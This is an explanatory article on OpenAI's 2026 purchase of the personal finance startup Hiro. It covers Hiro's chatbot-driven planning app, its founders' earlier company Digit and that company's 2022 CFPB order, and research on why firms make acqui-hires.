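# OpenAI's acquisition of the personal finance startup Hiro

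## What happened to Hiro in April 2026?

Hiro Finance was a small US startup that made a household financial planning app. It called the app an "AI personal CFO", software that would do for one person what a chief financial officer does for a company. On 13 April 2026 its founder, Ethan Bloch, announced on LinkedIn that the Hiro team was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hiro would close its app a week later. OpenAI confirmed the purchase to the technology news site TechCrunch, which first reported it, but made no further public statement at the time, according to Banking Dive.

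Hiro also posted a notice on its homepage. The company said it had helped clients "plan for and manage more than $1 billion in assets" and that joining OpenAI would let it pursue the same idea for a much broader audience (Bowden, 2026, *OpenAI Acquires Consumer Fintech Platform Hiro Finance*). Bloch made a similar case on LinkedIn, writing that personalized financial guidance had for decades been too expensive, too generic or too hard to get, and that ChatGPT was changing this (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Buys Personal Finance Platform Hiro*).

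The billion-dollar figure is most likely the total of what users had typed in or linked, such as savings and retirement accounts, though Hiro did not explain how it arrived at the number. Several outlets shortened the description to assets that Hiro helped clients "manage", which makes Hiro sound like an investment firm that held customers' money. Bloch had said in *Q&A*, a newsletter interview from around the New Year, that Hiro did not move money or trade investments for its users.

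### OpenAI and ChatGPT

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI financial planning startup Hiro Finance* (2026) gives the buyer's full name as OpenAI Group PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gives written answers to questions and requests typed in ordinary language.

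The AI inside ChatGPT is a large language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it becomes good at estimating how probable each possible continuation of a text is. The model writes an answer by picking a word or part of a word, adding it to the text so far, and repeating until the answer is complete. A model that has only learned to continue text may not respond helpfully to requests, so further training teaches it to do so.

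A model usually picks each piece of text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different tries, which matters when the question is about money. In American Banker's podcast interview *Digit founder Ethan Bloch's new gig*, Bloch gave the example of someone who gives a model their transactions and asks what they spent on food delivery last month. If the model does the sum itself as it writes, the total may come out slightly different each time. Hiro dealt with this by having ordinary program code do the arithmetic and the model report the result.

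Hiro had no language model of its own before OpenAI bought it. Bloch said in the same interview that Hiro used other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini, and tested new ones as they came out to see whether they did better on its own tests.

### The wind-down

Hiro closed in stages over 30 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a "personal AI CFO"* reported that it stopped accepting new sign-ups immediately. Existing users could use the app until 20 April and export their data through the settings page until 13 May, when Hiro was due to delete whatever remained on its servers. None of the data was to go to OpenAI.

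Reports differ on the export deadline and the deletion date. PYMNTS wrote that customers could export their data before the shutdown, which a user might have taken to mean before 20 April. Banking Dive, which took its dates from Hiro, said exports would stay open until 13 May, as did Bowden and The Decoder. SiliconANGLE gave 15 May as the deletion date, while PYMNTS, relying on Bloch, gave 13 May, as did The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*. The later date appears to be a mistake, because it would leave two days in which Hiro held data that its owners could no longer retrieve, and none of the other reports describes such a gap.

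Users therefore had a week to finish what they were doing in the app, then a little over three more weeks to collect their records. They could export the figures they had entered, but probably not the working forecast that Hiro built from them. This affected Bloch too. He had told Rachel that he gave up a complicated spreadsheet projecting his net worth 45 years ahead because he now just used Hiro.

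### The terms of the deal

Neither company disclosed a price, and outsiders have no good way to estimate it. The amount Hiro had raised would give a rough idea of what its investors needed to get back, but Hiro had never made that figure public, according to The Next Web and The Paypers' *OpenAI acquires AI personal finance startup Hiro Finance*. Its known investors were the venture capital firms Ribbit Capital, General Catalyst and Restive Ventures.

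On 6 May, Restive Ventures (2026), one of the three investors, announced that it had closed its $45 million third fund, and it named Hiro as one of that fund's investments and OpenAI as the acquirer. Restive says it writes the first check into companies at their earliest stages. It presumably meant to spread the fund over a number of them, so its stake in Hiro probably cost a small part of the $45 million. The size of Restive's fund does not limit what Ribbit and General Catalyst could have invested.

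Restive also reported that its first two funds were worth 6.3 times and 4 times their cost on paper, but it gave no such figure for Hiro. This omission is weak evidence that the price was modest. A firm promoting a new fund would have had good reason to mention a spectacular return, but OpenAI may have required the sellers to keep the terms confidential.

Reports of Hiro's size are more consistent. The Next Web reported that Hiro had about ten employees, all of whom were moving to OpenAI, and SiliconANGLE gave the same number. PYMNTS cited a less precise but compatible figure of under 50 from the company's LinkedIn profile.

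The price OpenAI paid for Hiro may never become public. Privately held companies in the US generally do not have to publish what they pay for a startup, and OpenAI is still privately held. It has since filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's value at $852 billion. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), published in September. Even a public prospectus might not include the price, since companies going public have to give details of acquisitions that are large relative to their own size. Bloch's previous company, the savings app Digit, sold for $211 million in 2021. If Hiro had cost as much, which nothing indicates, the price would have been about 0.02% of OpenAI's value.

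### Why reporters called it an acqui-hire

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. The buyer usually closes the product afterwards. In a more typical acquisition, the buyer wants something that will continue, such as a product with paying customers or a well-known brand. The legal steps can be the same, so outsiders mostly have to infer the buyer's purpose from what happens to the staff and the product.

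TechCrunch inferred that the deal was an acqui-hire because, as Banking Dive explained, Hiro's app was shutting down and its entire team was going to OpenAI. Bowden repeated the label and credited it to TechCrunch, so those reports amount to one judgment. The Decoder wrote that the deal had all the hallmarks of an acqui-hire. The companies described it in softer terms, with Hiro's notice using the phrase "joining forces".

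Other facts about Hiro support this reading. It had no subscription income for OpenAI to buy, because the app was free during its public beta (a test version open to anyone) and Bloch had not settled on a price. It had no language model that OpenAI might have wanted. The deal did not include users' data, and Hiro told users to export their records, which a company would not do if it were handing its customers to a new owner. That leaves about ten people, the code they had written and what they had learned from writing it.

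The deal was probably an "acqui-hire", though OpenAI did not say it bought Hiro for its staff, and Hiro's software complicates that description. SiliconANGLE expected OpenAI to use Hiro's technology as well as its financial expertise, most likely in tools for investment professionals. This is plausible, since a buyer normally gets a company's software, and Hiro had put considerable effort into a forecasting engine with a built-in US tax calculator. But neither company announced any plan for the software. SiliconANGLE noted that Hiro's notice left it unclear whether the planning features would come to ChatGPT. The Next Web, which got no reply from Bloch when it asked for further comment, could not tell whether OpenAI wanted a separate financial planning product or meant to add the expertise to its existing products.

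The closure also ended plans that were only a few months old. In the American Banker podcast interview, released on 16 December 2025, Bloch said he hoped Hiro would leave beta and start charging a subscription within about six months. He wanted to spend 2026 adding help with investment portfolios, taxes and estates, and to begin building Hiro into a trusted brand. He announced the sale less than four months after the interview came out. Either the talks with OpenAI moved quickly after that or Bloch could not mention them on air. Hiro's notice says the decision became clear as the team got to know the people at OpenAI, but it gives no dates for the talks.

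### How old Hiro was

News reports differ on when Hiro began. The Next Web and PYMNTS wrote that it dated from 2023, while Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Bolsters AI-Driven Financial Tools via Hiro Finance Acquisition* (2026) put its start in 2024. Bloch's account in the American Banker interview could explain both dates. He left Oportun, the lender that had bought Digit, around February 2023, on the same day as his colleague Rushabh Doshi. Bloch took a long break while Doshi studied language models. About nine months later, near the end of 2023, they compared notes and decided the models had become good enough to try an idea they had given up on at Digit. Bloch dated the start of Hiro to "early 2024", but he was speaking from memory, and the pair may have registered the company before they began work in earnest, so 2023 could also be right. The public evidence only narrows the start to around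 the end of 2023 or the beginning of 2024.

Sources also disagree about when Hiro launched. The Next Web and Crowdfund Insider both reported that Hiro had introduced its AI tool about five months before the deal, which means November 2025, and the host of the American Banker podcast gave the same month. *From day-trading bar mitzvah cash to founding Hiro* (2025), a directory listing for that podcast episode, gives October. Restive Ventures wrote that OpenAI's purchase came only three months after Hiro emerged "from stealth" (working without publicity), which would put the launch in January 2026. Restive may have been counting from a later announcement, since Bloch was already publicly discussing the app in December. It was also arguing that AI companies create value quickly, and a shorter interval suited that argument better.

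Most of the evidence supports a public launch in November. If that date is right, Bloch and Doshi's team spent nearly two years building Hiro, and the public could use it for a little over five months.

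## What had Hiro built, and who built it?

Hiro's app forecast a household's finances. Users described their situation to a chatbot, and the software projected their net worth (what they owned minus what they owed) over the next 45 years. They could then ask how a decision such as buying a house would change the projection. Shortly before the launch, Bloch said in The Architects' podcast episode *The Next Frontier* that a financial plan from a human adviser costs about $3,000 and takes five hours, while Hiro could produce one in 20 minutes for free.

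### From a conversation to a plan

The chatbot first asked simple questions, such as the user's age and where they lived, then asked about income and expenses. Users could also describe their savings and investments in the chat. The plan filled in next to the conversation, so users could see where each answer went. Bloch told American Banker that users could get a first forecast in a minute or two without linking a bank account. SiliconANGLE compared the result to a business intelligence dashboard, the page of charts and figures that managers use to track a company's sales and costs.

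To keep their plans current as balances changed, users could link their bank, brokerage, retirement and crypto accounts, along with loans and mortgages, according to Appfelstrudel's *Hiro*, a copy of the company's App Store listing. They could also upload statements. Hiro appears to have made the links through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks and brokers to apps with the customer's permission. The evidence is *Your AI financial planner*, an unofficial copy of what looks like the startup's old homepage. Hiro also had a "max privacy" setting, which Bloch said kept staff from seeing a user's information unless the user wrote to support and shared it.

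Once the plan existed, the user could ask for what-if scenarios, which are projections recalculated after changing one or more assumptions. Hiro's examples were buying a home, changing jobs and having children. SiliconANGLE gave the example of an investor who creates one version of a plan in which an asset gains 5% a year and another in which it gains 7%. Over 45 years, $100,000 grows to about $900,000 at 5% and to about $2.1 million at 7%, before tax and inflation. Nobody can know the right rate in advance, so comparing two versions is more informative than relying on a single forecast.

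Some users relied on these forecasts for big decisions. Bloch told Rachel about a client who quit her job and took time off after Hiro made her confident about her financial future. Founders pick stories like this to promote their products, and Bloch did not say how things turned out for her. In the same interview, he advised people to treat such software as a smart friend to bounce ideas off, not an oracle, because the friend "doesn't understand everything about you".

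### "Verifiable math"

Hiro's main selling point was that users could check its figures, so it left the arithmetic to ordinary program code. In the planning feature, the language model turned what the user said into entries in a financial model, and the code calculated the forecast from that model. Bloch said that if Hiro forecast a net worth of $10 million in some future year, a user could refresh the page a hundred times and the number would not change.

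The code included what Bloch called a "mini TurboTax", after the US tax-filing program. It used details such as the user's ZIP code and whether they filed alone or with a spouse to calculate income tax, tax on investments and contribution limits for certain accounts. Without such a calculator, a forecast would rely on a guess about how much of each year's income was left to save, and the error would build up over the decades.

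Users could check a plan in a spreadsheet view that, according to SiliconANGLE, showed all the data points behind it. Suppose a user told the chatbot that they earned $120,000, meaning before tax, and the model recorded it as income after tax. The forecast would be wrong every time, even though the code's arithmetic was correct. The user could spot the mistake in the spreadsheet, but only if they opened it and knew what the entry should have been.

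TechCrunch's report on the deal, which BusinessGhana reposted, described Hiro as "specifically trained to nail financial math", and Hiro's App Store listing advertised an AI that was "great at financial math". Both phrases suggest that the language model itself was unusually good at arithmetic. Bloch's account, in which code rather than the model did the math, is more detailed and probably more accurate.

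Much of Hiro's internal design is still not public. In the American Banker interview, Bloch did not say what Hiro's tests of new models contained or how often the models passed. He also did not say what rates of return and inflation the forecasts assumed when a user had no opinion, or whether the software showed a range of outcomes instead of a single line. Those default rates may have affected users' plans more than any arithmetic error would have, because a difference of two percentage points matters so much over 45 years.

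### Why it planned but did not pay

Hiro had not set out to build a planner. Bloch estimated that the team tried about 20 ideas. One early prototype answered questions about a user's spending. Another logged in to the user's account at Chase, a large US bank, and paid a bill for them.

The bill-paying prototypes "kind of worked", Bloch said on The Architects, but potential customers were not very interested. They told the team that making a credit card payment was easy but knowing how much to pay was hard. Similarly, people could sell a stock themselves but did not know how much to sell. So the team turned to the work of a wealth manager, starting with the financial plan. Bloch wanted to serve the millions of higher-income US households that, in his view, could not get good advice because there were too few advisers.

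### What the $1 billion figure means

This history helps explain the claim that Hiro had helped clients "plan for and manage" more than $1 billion. When an investment firm says it manages $1 billion, it usually means that clients have authorized it to decide what to buy and sell with that money, or to recommend trades and carry them out. A bank or broker normally holds the assets. Many firms charge a percentage of the total. At a common rate of 1%, $1 billion would bring in $10 million a year.

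Hiro had no such authority and charged nothing. A user with $800,000 in a retirement account could include that balance in a forecast but still made every decision about the money. "Manage" probably had its everyday meaning of keeping one's finances in order, as it did in the App Store listing, which called Hiro an "all-in-one app to manage your wealth".

The figure is also a poor guide to how many people used the app. A thousand households with $1 million each would reach it, and Hiro was aiming at fairly well-off people. The App Store listing showed a perfect score of 5, but from only 23 ratings. Most people never rate an app, so the low count is only weak evidence of a small audience. The total could also include made-up amounts, if Hiro counted what people typed in while trying out the app.

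### Ethan Bloch and Flowtown

Bloch had been interested in money since childhood. In 1998, he persuaded his parents to let him trade stocks with a large part of his bar mitzvah money. He told American Banker that the money tripled over the next couple of years and that he lost all of it when the technology bubble burst. He later studied business at the University of Florida and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area around 2008.

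There he started Flowtown, which made software that small businesses used to market themselves on Twitter and Facebook. Just Go Grind (2021), a podcast for entrepreneurs, called it his first successful Silicon Valley venture. Demandforce, which later became part of the software maker Intuit, bought Flowtown in October 2011, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ethan Bloch*. TechCrunch gave the price as $4.5 million and The Next Web gave it as $5 million, which may be the same figure rounded up.

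TechCrunch also reported that Bloch said Hiro was his 15th project and the first 13 had failed. It listed Flowtown as the 14th, which leaves no place for Digit, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The Flowtown sale gave Bloch enough money to choose what to do next. Around that time he read "The Investment Counselor", a science fiction short story by Orson Scott Card. Its hero has saved humanity but does not know how to file his taxes, and an AI named Jane offers to sort them out. Bloch decided that everyone should have an AI like Jane, and Digit was his first attempt to build one.

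### How Digit worked

Digit began as a chatbot, which Bloch says was the first in finance. Customers could ask for their balance or how much they had saved, but the software could not help with harder questions, such as how to think about opening a retirement account. Digit dropped the chatbot around 2017 or 2018, and Bloch came to think that automation was a better way to help people. With Hiro, he largely returned to the chatbot idea.

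Automatic saving did work at Digit. A customer gave the app access to their checking account, and its algorithm used the money coming in and going out to estimate how much they could spare. It then moved that amount into savings, usually in small sums. Fortune (2015) reported that the savings accounts were covered by the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, and that Digit sent customers updates by text message. The company later added ways to pay down debt and set money aside for bills.

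Three months after its launch in early 2015, Digit was moving more than $1 million a week, Fortune reported. By May 2021, according to Just Go Grind, it had moved over $5 billion in total, and customers had paid down more than $180 million of debt. Bloch puts the final total at $9 billion. He said a little over 3.5 million people used Digit in one interview and around 4 million in another, so the average was roughly $2,250 to $2,600 per person.

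All these totals appear to come from Digit or from Bloch. The $9 billion "saved" is most likely the sum of all transfers out of checking accounts, including money that customers later took back and spent. That was probably a lot of money, because Digit encouraged people to save for things like vacations. The totals also don't show how much customers would have saved without the app. The $9 billion is still more concrete than Hiro's $1 billion, because the money did move.

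### The sale to Oportun

In November 2021 Digit agreed to be bought by Oportun, which makes small loans. Digit had about 600,000 paying members, according to Bloomberg News' *Fintech Lender Oportun to Buy Online Banking Platform Digit* (2021). Bloch was to keep running Digit, and all of its employees would join Oportun. Oportun wanted the product as well as the staff. Its chief executive, Raul Vazquez, said that buying Digit would get Oportun into online banking three to five years sooner than building its own service. The savings product was still available under Oportun's name when Bloch spoke to American Banker in late 2025.

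There are at least five published figures for the price of Digit. Oportun announced the deal at $212.9 million, with $114.4 million in cash and $98.5 million in shares. When the sale closed in December, Oportun gave a final figure of $211.1 million because the cash portion had fallen slightly. FT Partners, the investment bank that advised Digit, put the price at $238 million. Bloch has put it at about $230 million, according to TechCrunch, and at around $250 million on The Architects.

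Oportun's closing figure is the best one to use because it comes from the buyer and includes the final adjustments. FT Partners and Oportun gave the same cash amount, so the difference of about $25 million must be in the rest of the price. The bank may have valued the shares differently or included stock for employees that Oportun left out. Bloch's higher figures may have a similar explanation, but he was also speaking from memory. On The Architects he wrongly dated the sale to 2023, the year he left Oportun.

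### Rushabh Doshi

Rushabh Doshi co-founded Hiro with Bloch. He started as a software engineer at Microsoft in 2003 and joined Digit as chief technology officer in 2020, according to *Who is Rushabh Doshi, Co-Founder of Hiro Finance bought by OpenAI?* (Tiwari, 2026). He had also been a senior director of product management at Facebook. He was interim chief technology officer of Oportun when he left in 2023.

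Bloch and Doshi wanted a small team that could move fast, so they first hired people they had worked with before. Bloch did not say how many came from Digit. He has kept working on personal finance since the deal. FinRegLab, a US research organization that studies financial technology and regulation, lists him on a project advisory board as "OpenAI, Personal Finance".

### The 2022 order over Digit's algorithm

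On 10 August 2022, about eight months after Oportun completed the purchase, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an order against Digit for deceiving customers about the automatic savings tool on which Bloch had built the company. Digit had told customers that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and had given them a "no overdraft guarantee". Its marketing also promised that the algorithm would save the "perfect amount", according to Hudson Cook's *CFPB announces $2.7 million fine against consumer budget management fintech company*.

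An overdraft happens when an account falls below zero, and US banks often charge a fee for it. Any tool that moves money based on a forecast can cause one. Suppose a customer has $300 in checking and Digit's algorithm moves $40 into savings because it predicts only small bills. If a $270 payment then comes out, the account is overdrawn by $10, when it would have had $30 left without the transfer. The CFPB found that Digit's tool "routinely" caused overdrafts and that the company received complaints about them every day.

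Digit had promised to reimburse customers when this happened. It received nearly 70,000 reimbursement requests from 2017 on, and the CFPB found that it often denied them. Digit also held customers' savings in an account under its own name and had told them it would not keep any of the interest. The agency found that it had kept a significant amount from as early as mid-2017.

Digit had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and repay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had wrongly denied, according to CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC*. The penalty was slightly less than the $3 million Digit would have collected in one month's subscriptions if it still had 600,000 members paying $5 each.

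The $68,145 repayment looks small next to 70,000 requests, because overdraft fees at the time were often around $30 to $35 and it would cover only about 2,000 of them. Digit may have already paid most of the valid claims, or many requests may have concerned fees that its transfers had not caused. The sum was also a minimum, so the final bill may have been higher. If each person asked once, the requests came from only about 2% of Digit's 3.5 million users. But for those affected, one fee could cost as much as six months of the service, and Digit had marketed the app to people who had trouble saving.

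The CFPB's announcement of the order includes no response from Digit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022) described the order as a settlement of the agency's claims, so Digit agreed to it instead of contesting the case. Companies often settle such cases without admitting the findings. The order was against the company, not Bloch or Doshi personally, but Bloch had been chief executive throughout the years in question and Doshi had run Digit's technology since 2020.

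Hiro could not have caused overdrafts in this way, because it did not move money. A bad forecast would harm users only if they acted on it, but they could take much longer to notice the mistake. A Digit customer would see an overdraft fee within days, while someone who retired too early because of a faulty plan might not find out for 20 years. Bloch told American Banker that people needed to be able to check an AI's numbers before trusting it with their finances. He did not mention the Digit order, and the interviewer did not ask about it.

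## Why would OpenAI buy a team and let its product close?

OpenAI could have offered jobs to Bloch, Doshi and their colleagues without buying Hiro. Instead it bought the company, which meant satisfying three investors as well as about ten employees, and then let the app close. Legal and economic research on why technology companies make deals like this helps explain the purchase, but it is harder to establish what OpenAI wanted the team to do.

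### Who gets paid

When a company buys a startup for its product, most of the price usually goes to the founders, investors and employees who own stock in the startup. Venture capital firms normally hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders and employees get anything for their shares.

In an acqui-hire, the buyer sets aside much of the price to keep the staff. The team typically gets this money only if it stays for a set period or meets goals such as finishing a product, according to *What is an acquihire?*, a guide from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises startups.

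Suppose a buyer offers $20 million for a startup whose investors put in $10 million. If the whole sum went to shareholders, the investors could take back their $10 million and the founders and employees would share the rest. But the buyer might pay only $8 million for the shares and promise the other $12 million to staff who stay for four years. The investors would then receive the whole $8 million, a loss of $2 million. The founders and employees would get nothing for their shares, but they could earn $12 million by staying, $2 million more than in the first case.

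This puts founders in an awkward position, because they negotiate for their investors while discussing their own future pay. In *Acqui-hiring* (2013), the first detailed legal study of these deals, Coyle and Polsky called the division of the price the most significant issue in the negotiations. They interviewed entrepreneurs, venture capitalists, lawyers and buyers' representatives, and found no settled rule for it. They predicted that giving investors their money back would become the norm.

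That norm seems to have caught on only partly. Investors in many of these deals still recover less than they put in, according to Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire basics*, a guide from another law firm. They have some bargaining power because they usually have to approve the sale. Cooley GO's guide for buyers, *What to know before acquihiring a team*, warns that investors may prefer to keep the startup independent in the hope of a better price later.

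When a buyer pays founders in its own stock for shares they already own, it can ask them to "revest" the new stock, which means they lose some of it if they leave early. OpenAI reportedly paid entirely in stock for Convogo, which made software for executive coaches, and hired its three founders in January 2026 (*OpenAI Acqui-hires Convogo Team, Shuts Down Leadership Software Product*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). It may have done the same with Hiro, but neither company has described how OpenAI paid or how the sellers divided the payment.

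Buyers often set the price per employee. According to a Cooley GO guide last reviewed in January 2022, the usual range was a few hundred thousand dollars to $2 million each. For ten people, that would be roughly $3 million to $20 million. Hiro could easily have cost more, because the guide predates ChatGPT and the competition for AI staff that followed, and because Hiro's founder, unlike most, had already sold a company for over $200 million.

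Both law firms describe acqui-hires as a common end for startups that cannot raise more money. Nothing public suggests that Hiro was in this position. It had well-known investors and had launched only about five months earlier. But it had no income, and a subscription business would have needed money for marketing and support before it could cover its costs.

### Why not hire people one by one?

California law makes it easy for employees to change jobs, so Coyle and Polsky asked why a large company would pay for a startup it did not want. Their main answer was the social ties in Silicon Valley, where a company that takes a startup's engineers without paying its investors may find those investors less friendly later. This could well apply to Hiro, because Ribbit and General Catalyst back many other startups that OpenAI might later want to buy or work with.

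Tax may also play a part. The US generally taxes long-term profits on shares at lower rates than wages. For someone in the top federal bracket, $1 million received for shares could mean about $170,000 less tax than $1 million in salary. Coyle and Polsky argued that such savings, along with the way people perceive gains and losses, make acqui-hires cheaper, or at least seem cheaper. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024), in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, were less convinced. They questioned whether it is legal to relabel pay as money for shares, and pointed out that the buyer may have to pay the startup's investors a lot, when they would get nothing if it hired the staff directly.

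A team may also be worth more than its members are separately. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, cited research in which startup and patenting teams did much worse after losing a member. He added that outsiders often cannot tell who did the important work, so a company that tries to pick the best two or three people may pick the wrong ones. Hiro's founders and first hires had already worked together.

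This explanation has limits too. Bar-Isaac and colleagues noted that companies do hire whole teams directly. They also cited a finding by Boyacıoğlu, Özdemir and Karim that buyers break up more than 20% of acqui-hired teams. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Hiro's staff still work as a group.

Buying a startup can also prevent legal trouble. Hiro presumably owned the code its employees had written, and might have objected if they had rebuilt the same planner at OpenAI. A buyer that wants only the people can ask the startup to waive any claims over the hiring and to license its intellectual property, but OpenAI did not need to do this because it bought the company.

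The simplest explanation for closing the app is that running it would have kept the team from other work. Someone would have had to answer customers, update the tax calculator and protect data from linked accounts, all for a product that earned nothing. Hiro also ran partly on Google's Gemini, which OpenAI probably wouldn't have wanted to keep paying for. And any planner the team built into ChatGPT would have competed with Hiro's.

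### Do acquired employees stay?

A company that buys a startup for its staff cannot make them stay, so it takes a risk on how many will. Kim studied 3,700 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011, using US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. He compared about 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching workers on earnings, age and gender.

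In the year after the deal, 66% of acquired workers stayed with the buyer, compared with 88% of ordinary hires. The gap narrowed over time, which Kim took as a sign that people who fit in badly tend to leave quickly.

The 66% figure probably overstates how many people a buyer keeps. Kim left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who never really started at the new company, and counted only those who worked there for at least two quarters. If a startup had 100 employees and 10 never moved to the buyer, about 59 would remain a year later.

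Kim's explanation was that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most startup employees have no say in who buys their company. Acquired workers left more often when their old company was more "entrepreneurial" than the buyer, as measured by how often people who left each company went on to join startups. This mismatch made almost no difference to whether ordinary hires left. The highest-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from the second year. They may have been waiting for their shares, which workers usually receive over three or four years, often with none in the first.

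The records do not show whether workers quit or were fired. Kim found no meaningful difference in departures between startups with patents and those without, though startups with patents should have lost more people if buyers were mostly taking the technology and dismissing the staff. Acquired workers who left also did not seem much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. Mass firings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

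Ng and Stuart (2022) reached a similar result using different data. In *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, they matched two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies to more than 30 million resumes. Acquired employees stayed for 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly, according to Bar-Isaac and colleagues' summary. The gap was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, who are often the targets of an acqui-hire.

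Workers may be more likely to stay after smaller deals. Chatterji and Patro used press releases and internet searches to find 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013. The average deal involved about six workers, and 90% of the workers stayed for more than a year. Most of the deals cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. Kim's startups had an average of about 62 acquired workers each, and buyers probably wanted many of those startups for their products. Hiro looks more like the companies in Chatterji and Patro's sample. But companies are more likely to announce deals they feel good about, so the 90% may be too high for acqui-hires in general.

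Kim's published version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that the gap in retention was smaller when acquired workers had spent longer at the startup, when its founders stayed, or when the buyer kept it as a separate unit. Hiro's founder moved to OpenAI with the team, which is a good sign. But the company was little more than two years old, and OpenAI seems to have absorbed it.

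Practice may also help buyers keep the people they acquire. In Kim's draft, the extra departures caused by a poor match fell by 0.9 percentage points for each startup the buyer had already bought. OpenAI had some experience by the time it bought Hiro, having made nine acquisitions in the year or so to January 2026.

### Can acqui-hires hurt workers?

Bar-Isaac and colleagues proposed a less friendly reason for buying a startup, which is to remove a rival bidder for staff. The only employer hiring a certain kind of worker, which economists call a monopsony, can pay those workers less.

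The argument is a mathematical model with one employee, one startup and one large buyer. Suppose the employee's work is worth $500,000 a year to the startup and $550,000 to the buyer. She enjoys working at the startup and would give up $100,000 a year to stay. The lowest wage anyone can pay her is $200,000.

If the buyer tries to hire her directly, the two companies bid against each other. The startup can offer up to $500,000, and she values staying there at another $100,000, so the buyer would have to pay $600,000 for work it values at $550,000. The buyer gives up, but the startup still has to raise her wage to $450,000 to keep her.

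If the buyer purchases the startup instead, it pays the owners $300,000, which is the profit they would have made by keeping her at the lowest wage. The buyer then has no rival bidder, so it pays her only $200,000. It spends $500,000 in total and makes a profit of $50,000.

| | Employee's wage plus enjoyment | Startup owners | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buyer appears | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
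| Buyer tries to hire her directly | $550,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Buyer acquires the startup | $200,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |

In this example, the purchase leaves the employee worse off than if the buyer had never appeared. It also lowers total welfare, because she produces $50,000 more in her new job but loses $100,000 worth of enjoyment. In an extended version of the model, such a loss can occur even if she has no special attachment to the startup. The buyer can threaten to poach her if the owners refuse to sell, which lowers the company's price.

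The model assumes that very few employers can make full use of the worker's skills. That may be true in some narrow fields, but Hiro's engineers could probably have found work at other AI companies, banks or financial startups. The model also predicts that the owners will be paid for the company and the employee will get the minimum, but the law firms describe deals in which most of the price goes to staff and investors often lose money. It best fits junior employees who have little stock and no part in the negotiations.

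*Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026) summarizes an American Bar Association webinar in May 2026 at which speakers defended acqui-hires. Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, said the worry about suppressed wages was hard to reconcile with complaints that AI staff are paid too much. Google has made such deals itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer and former official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, warned that closer scrutiny could discourage investment in startups by removing a way for investors to exit. Many startups fail, and an acqui-hire can give investors some money back and the staff new jobs.

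Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School added that acqui-hired employees are about 25% more likely to leave in a given year than direct hires. He took this as evidence against "talent hoarding", in which a company hires skilled people to keep them from rivals. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Bar-Isaac and colleagues, who expect acquired workers to leave more often because people who loved working at a startup may join another one.

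### Would regulators have reviewed the deal?

US law requires companies to notify the government of certain large acquisitions and wait for a review before completing them. The minimum deal size rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, about two months before the Hiro announcement, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). With ten employees, Hiro would have had to cost more than $13 million per employee to reach that minimum.

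Even a higher price might not have required a filing. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the requirement also depends on the companies' size. A software startup like Hiro would generally need at least $26.8 million in assets for it to apply. Hiro's assets are not public and such filings are confidential, so the lack of news about a filing is weak evidence about the price.

The FTC can investigate smaller deals too, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in a note to clients, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In January 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was starting to examine acqui-hires "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Another commissioner, Mark Meador, compared some acqui-hires to buying a competitor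 to kill it, "but for ultra-skilled labor".

Ferguson was mainly concerned with what lawyers call reverse acqui-hires. In these deals, a large company hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology but leaves the startup in place, so there may be no acquisition to report. The FTC's top antitrust official said in March that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department has since investigated Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq, which kept operating afterwards.

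OpenAI bought Hiro outright, so the deal did not use this workaround. A regulator could still ask whether OpenAI had removed a future competitor. That case would be hard to make because Hiro was a free app with no known market share, in a field that includes banks, brokers and large software companies.

### What did OpenAI want the team for?

Reporters offered three explanations for the purchase. The most obvious was that OpenAI wanted to add financial planning to ChatGPT. Hiro implied this in its notice when it mentioned reaching a much broader audience, and its team already knew how to do this work.

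SiliconANGLE's alternative, tools for investment professionals, fit OpenAI's recent releases. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a ChatGPT plugin for Excel that could summarize complicated spreadsheets and build new ones, such as company budgets. It had also added connections to financial data from S&P Global and FactSet. Its rival Anthropic offered similar connections and a version of its chatbot, Claude, for finance professionals.

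SiliconANGLE's other reason was that Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, had reportedly told employees in March that the company was moving resources away from "side quests" and toward products for businesses. A planning app for households sounded like one of those side quests.

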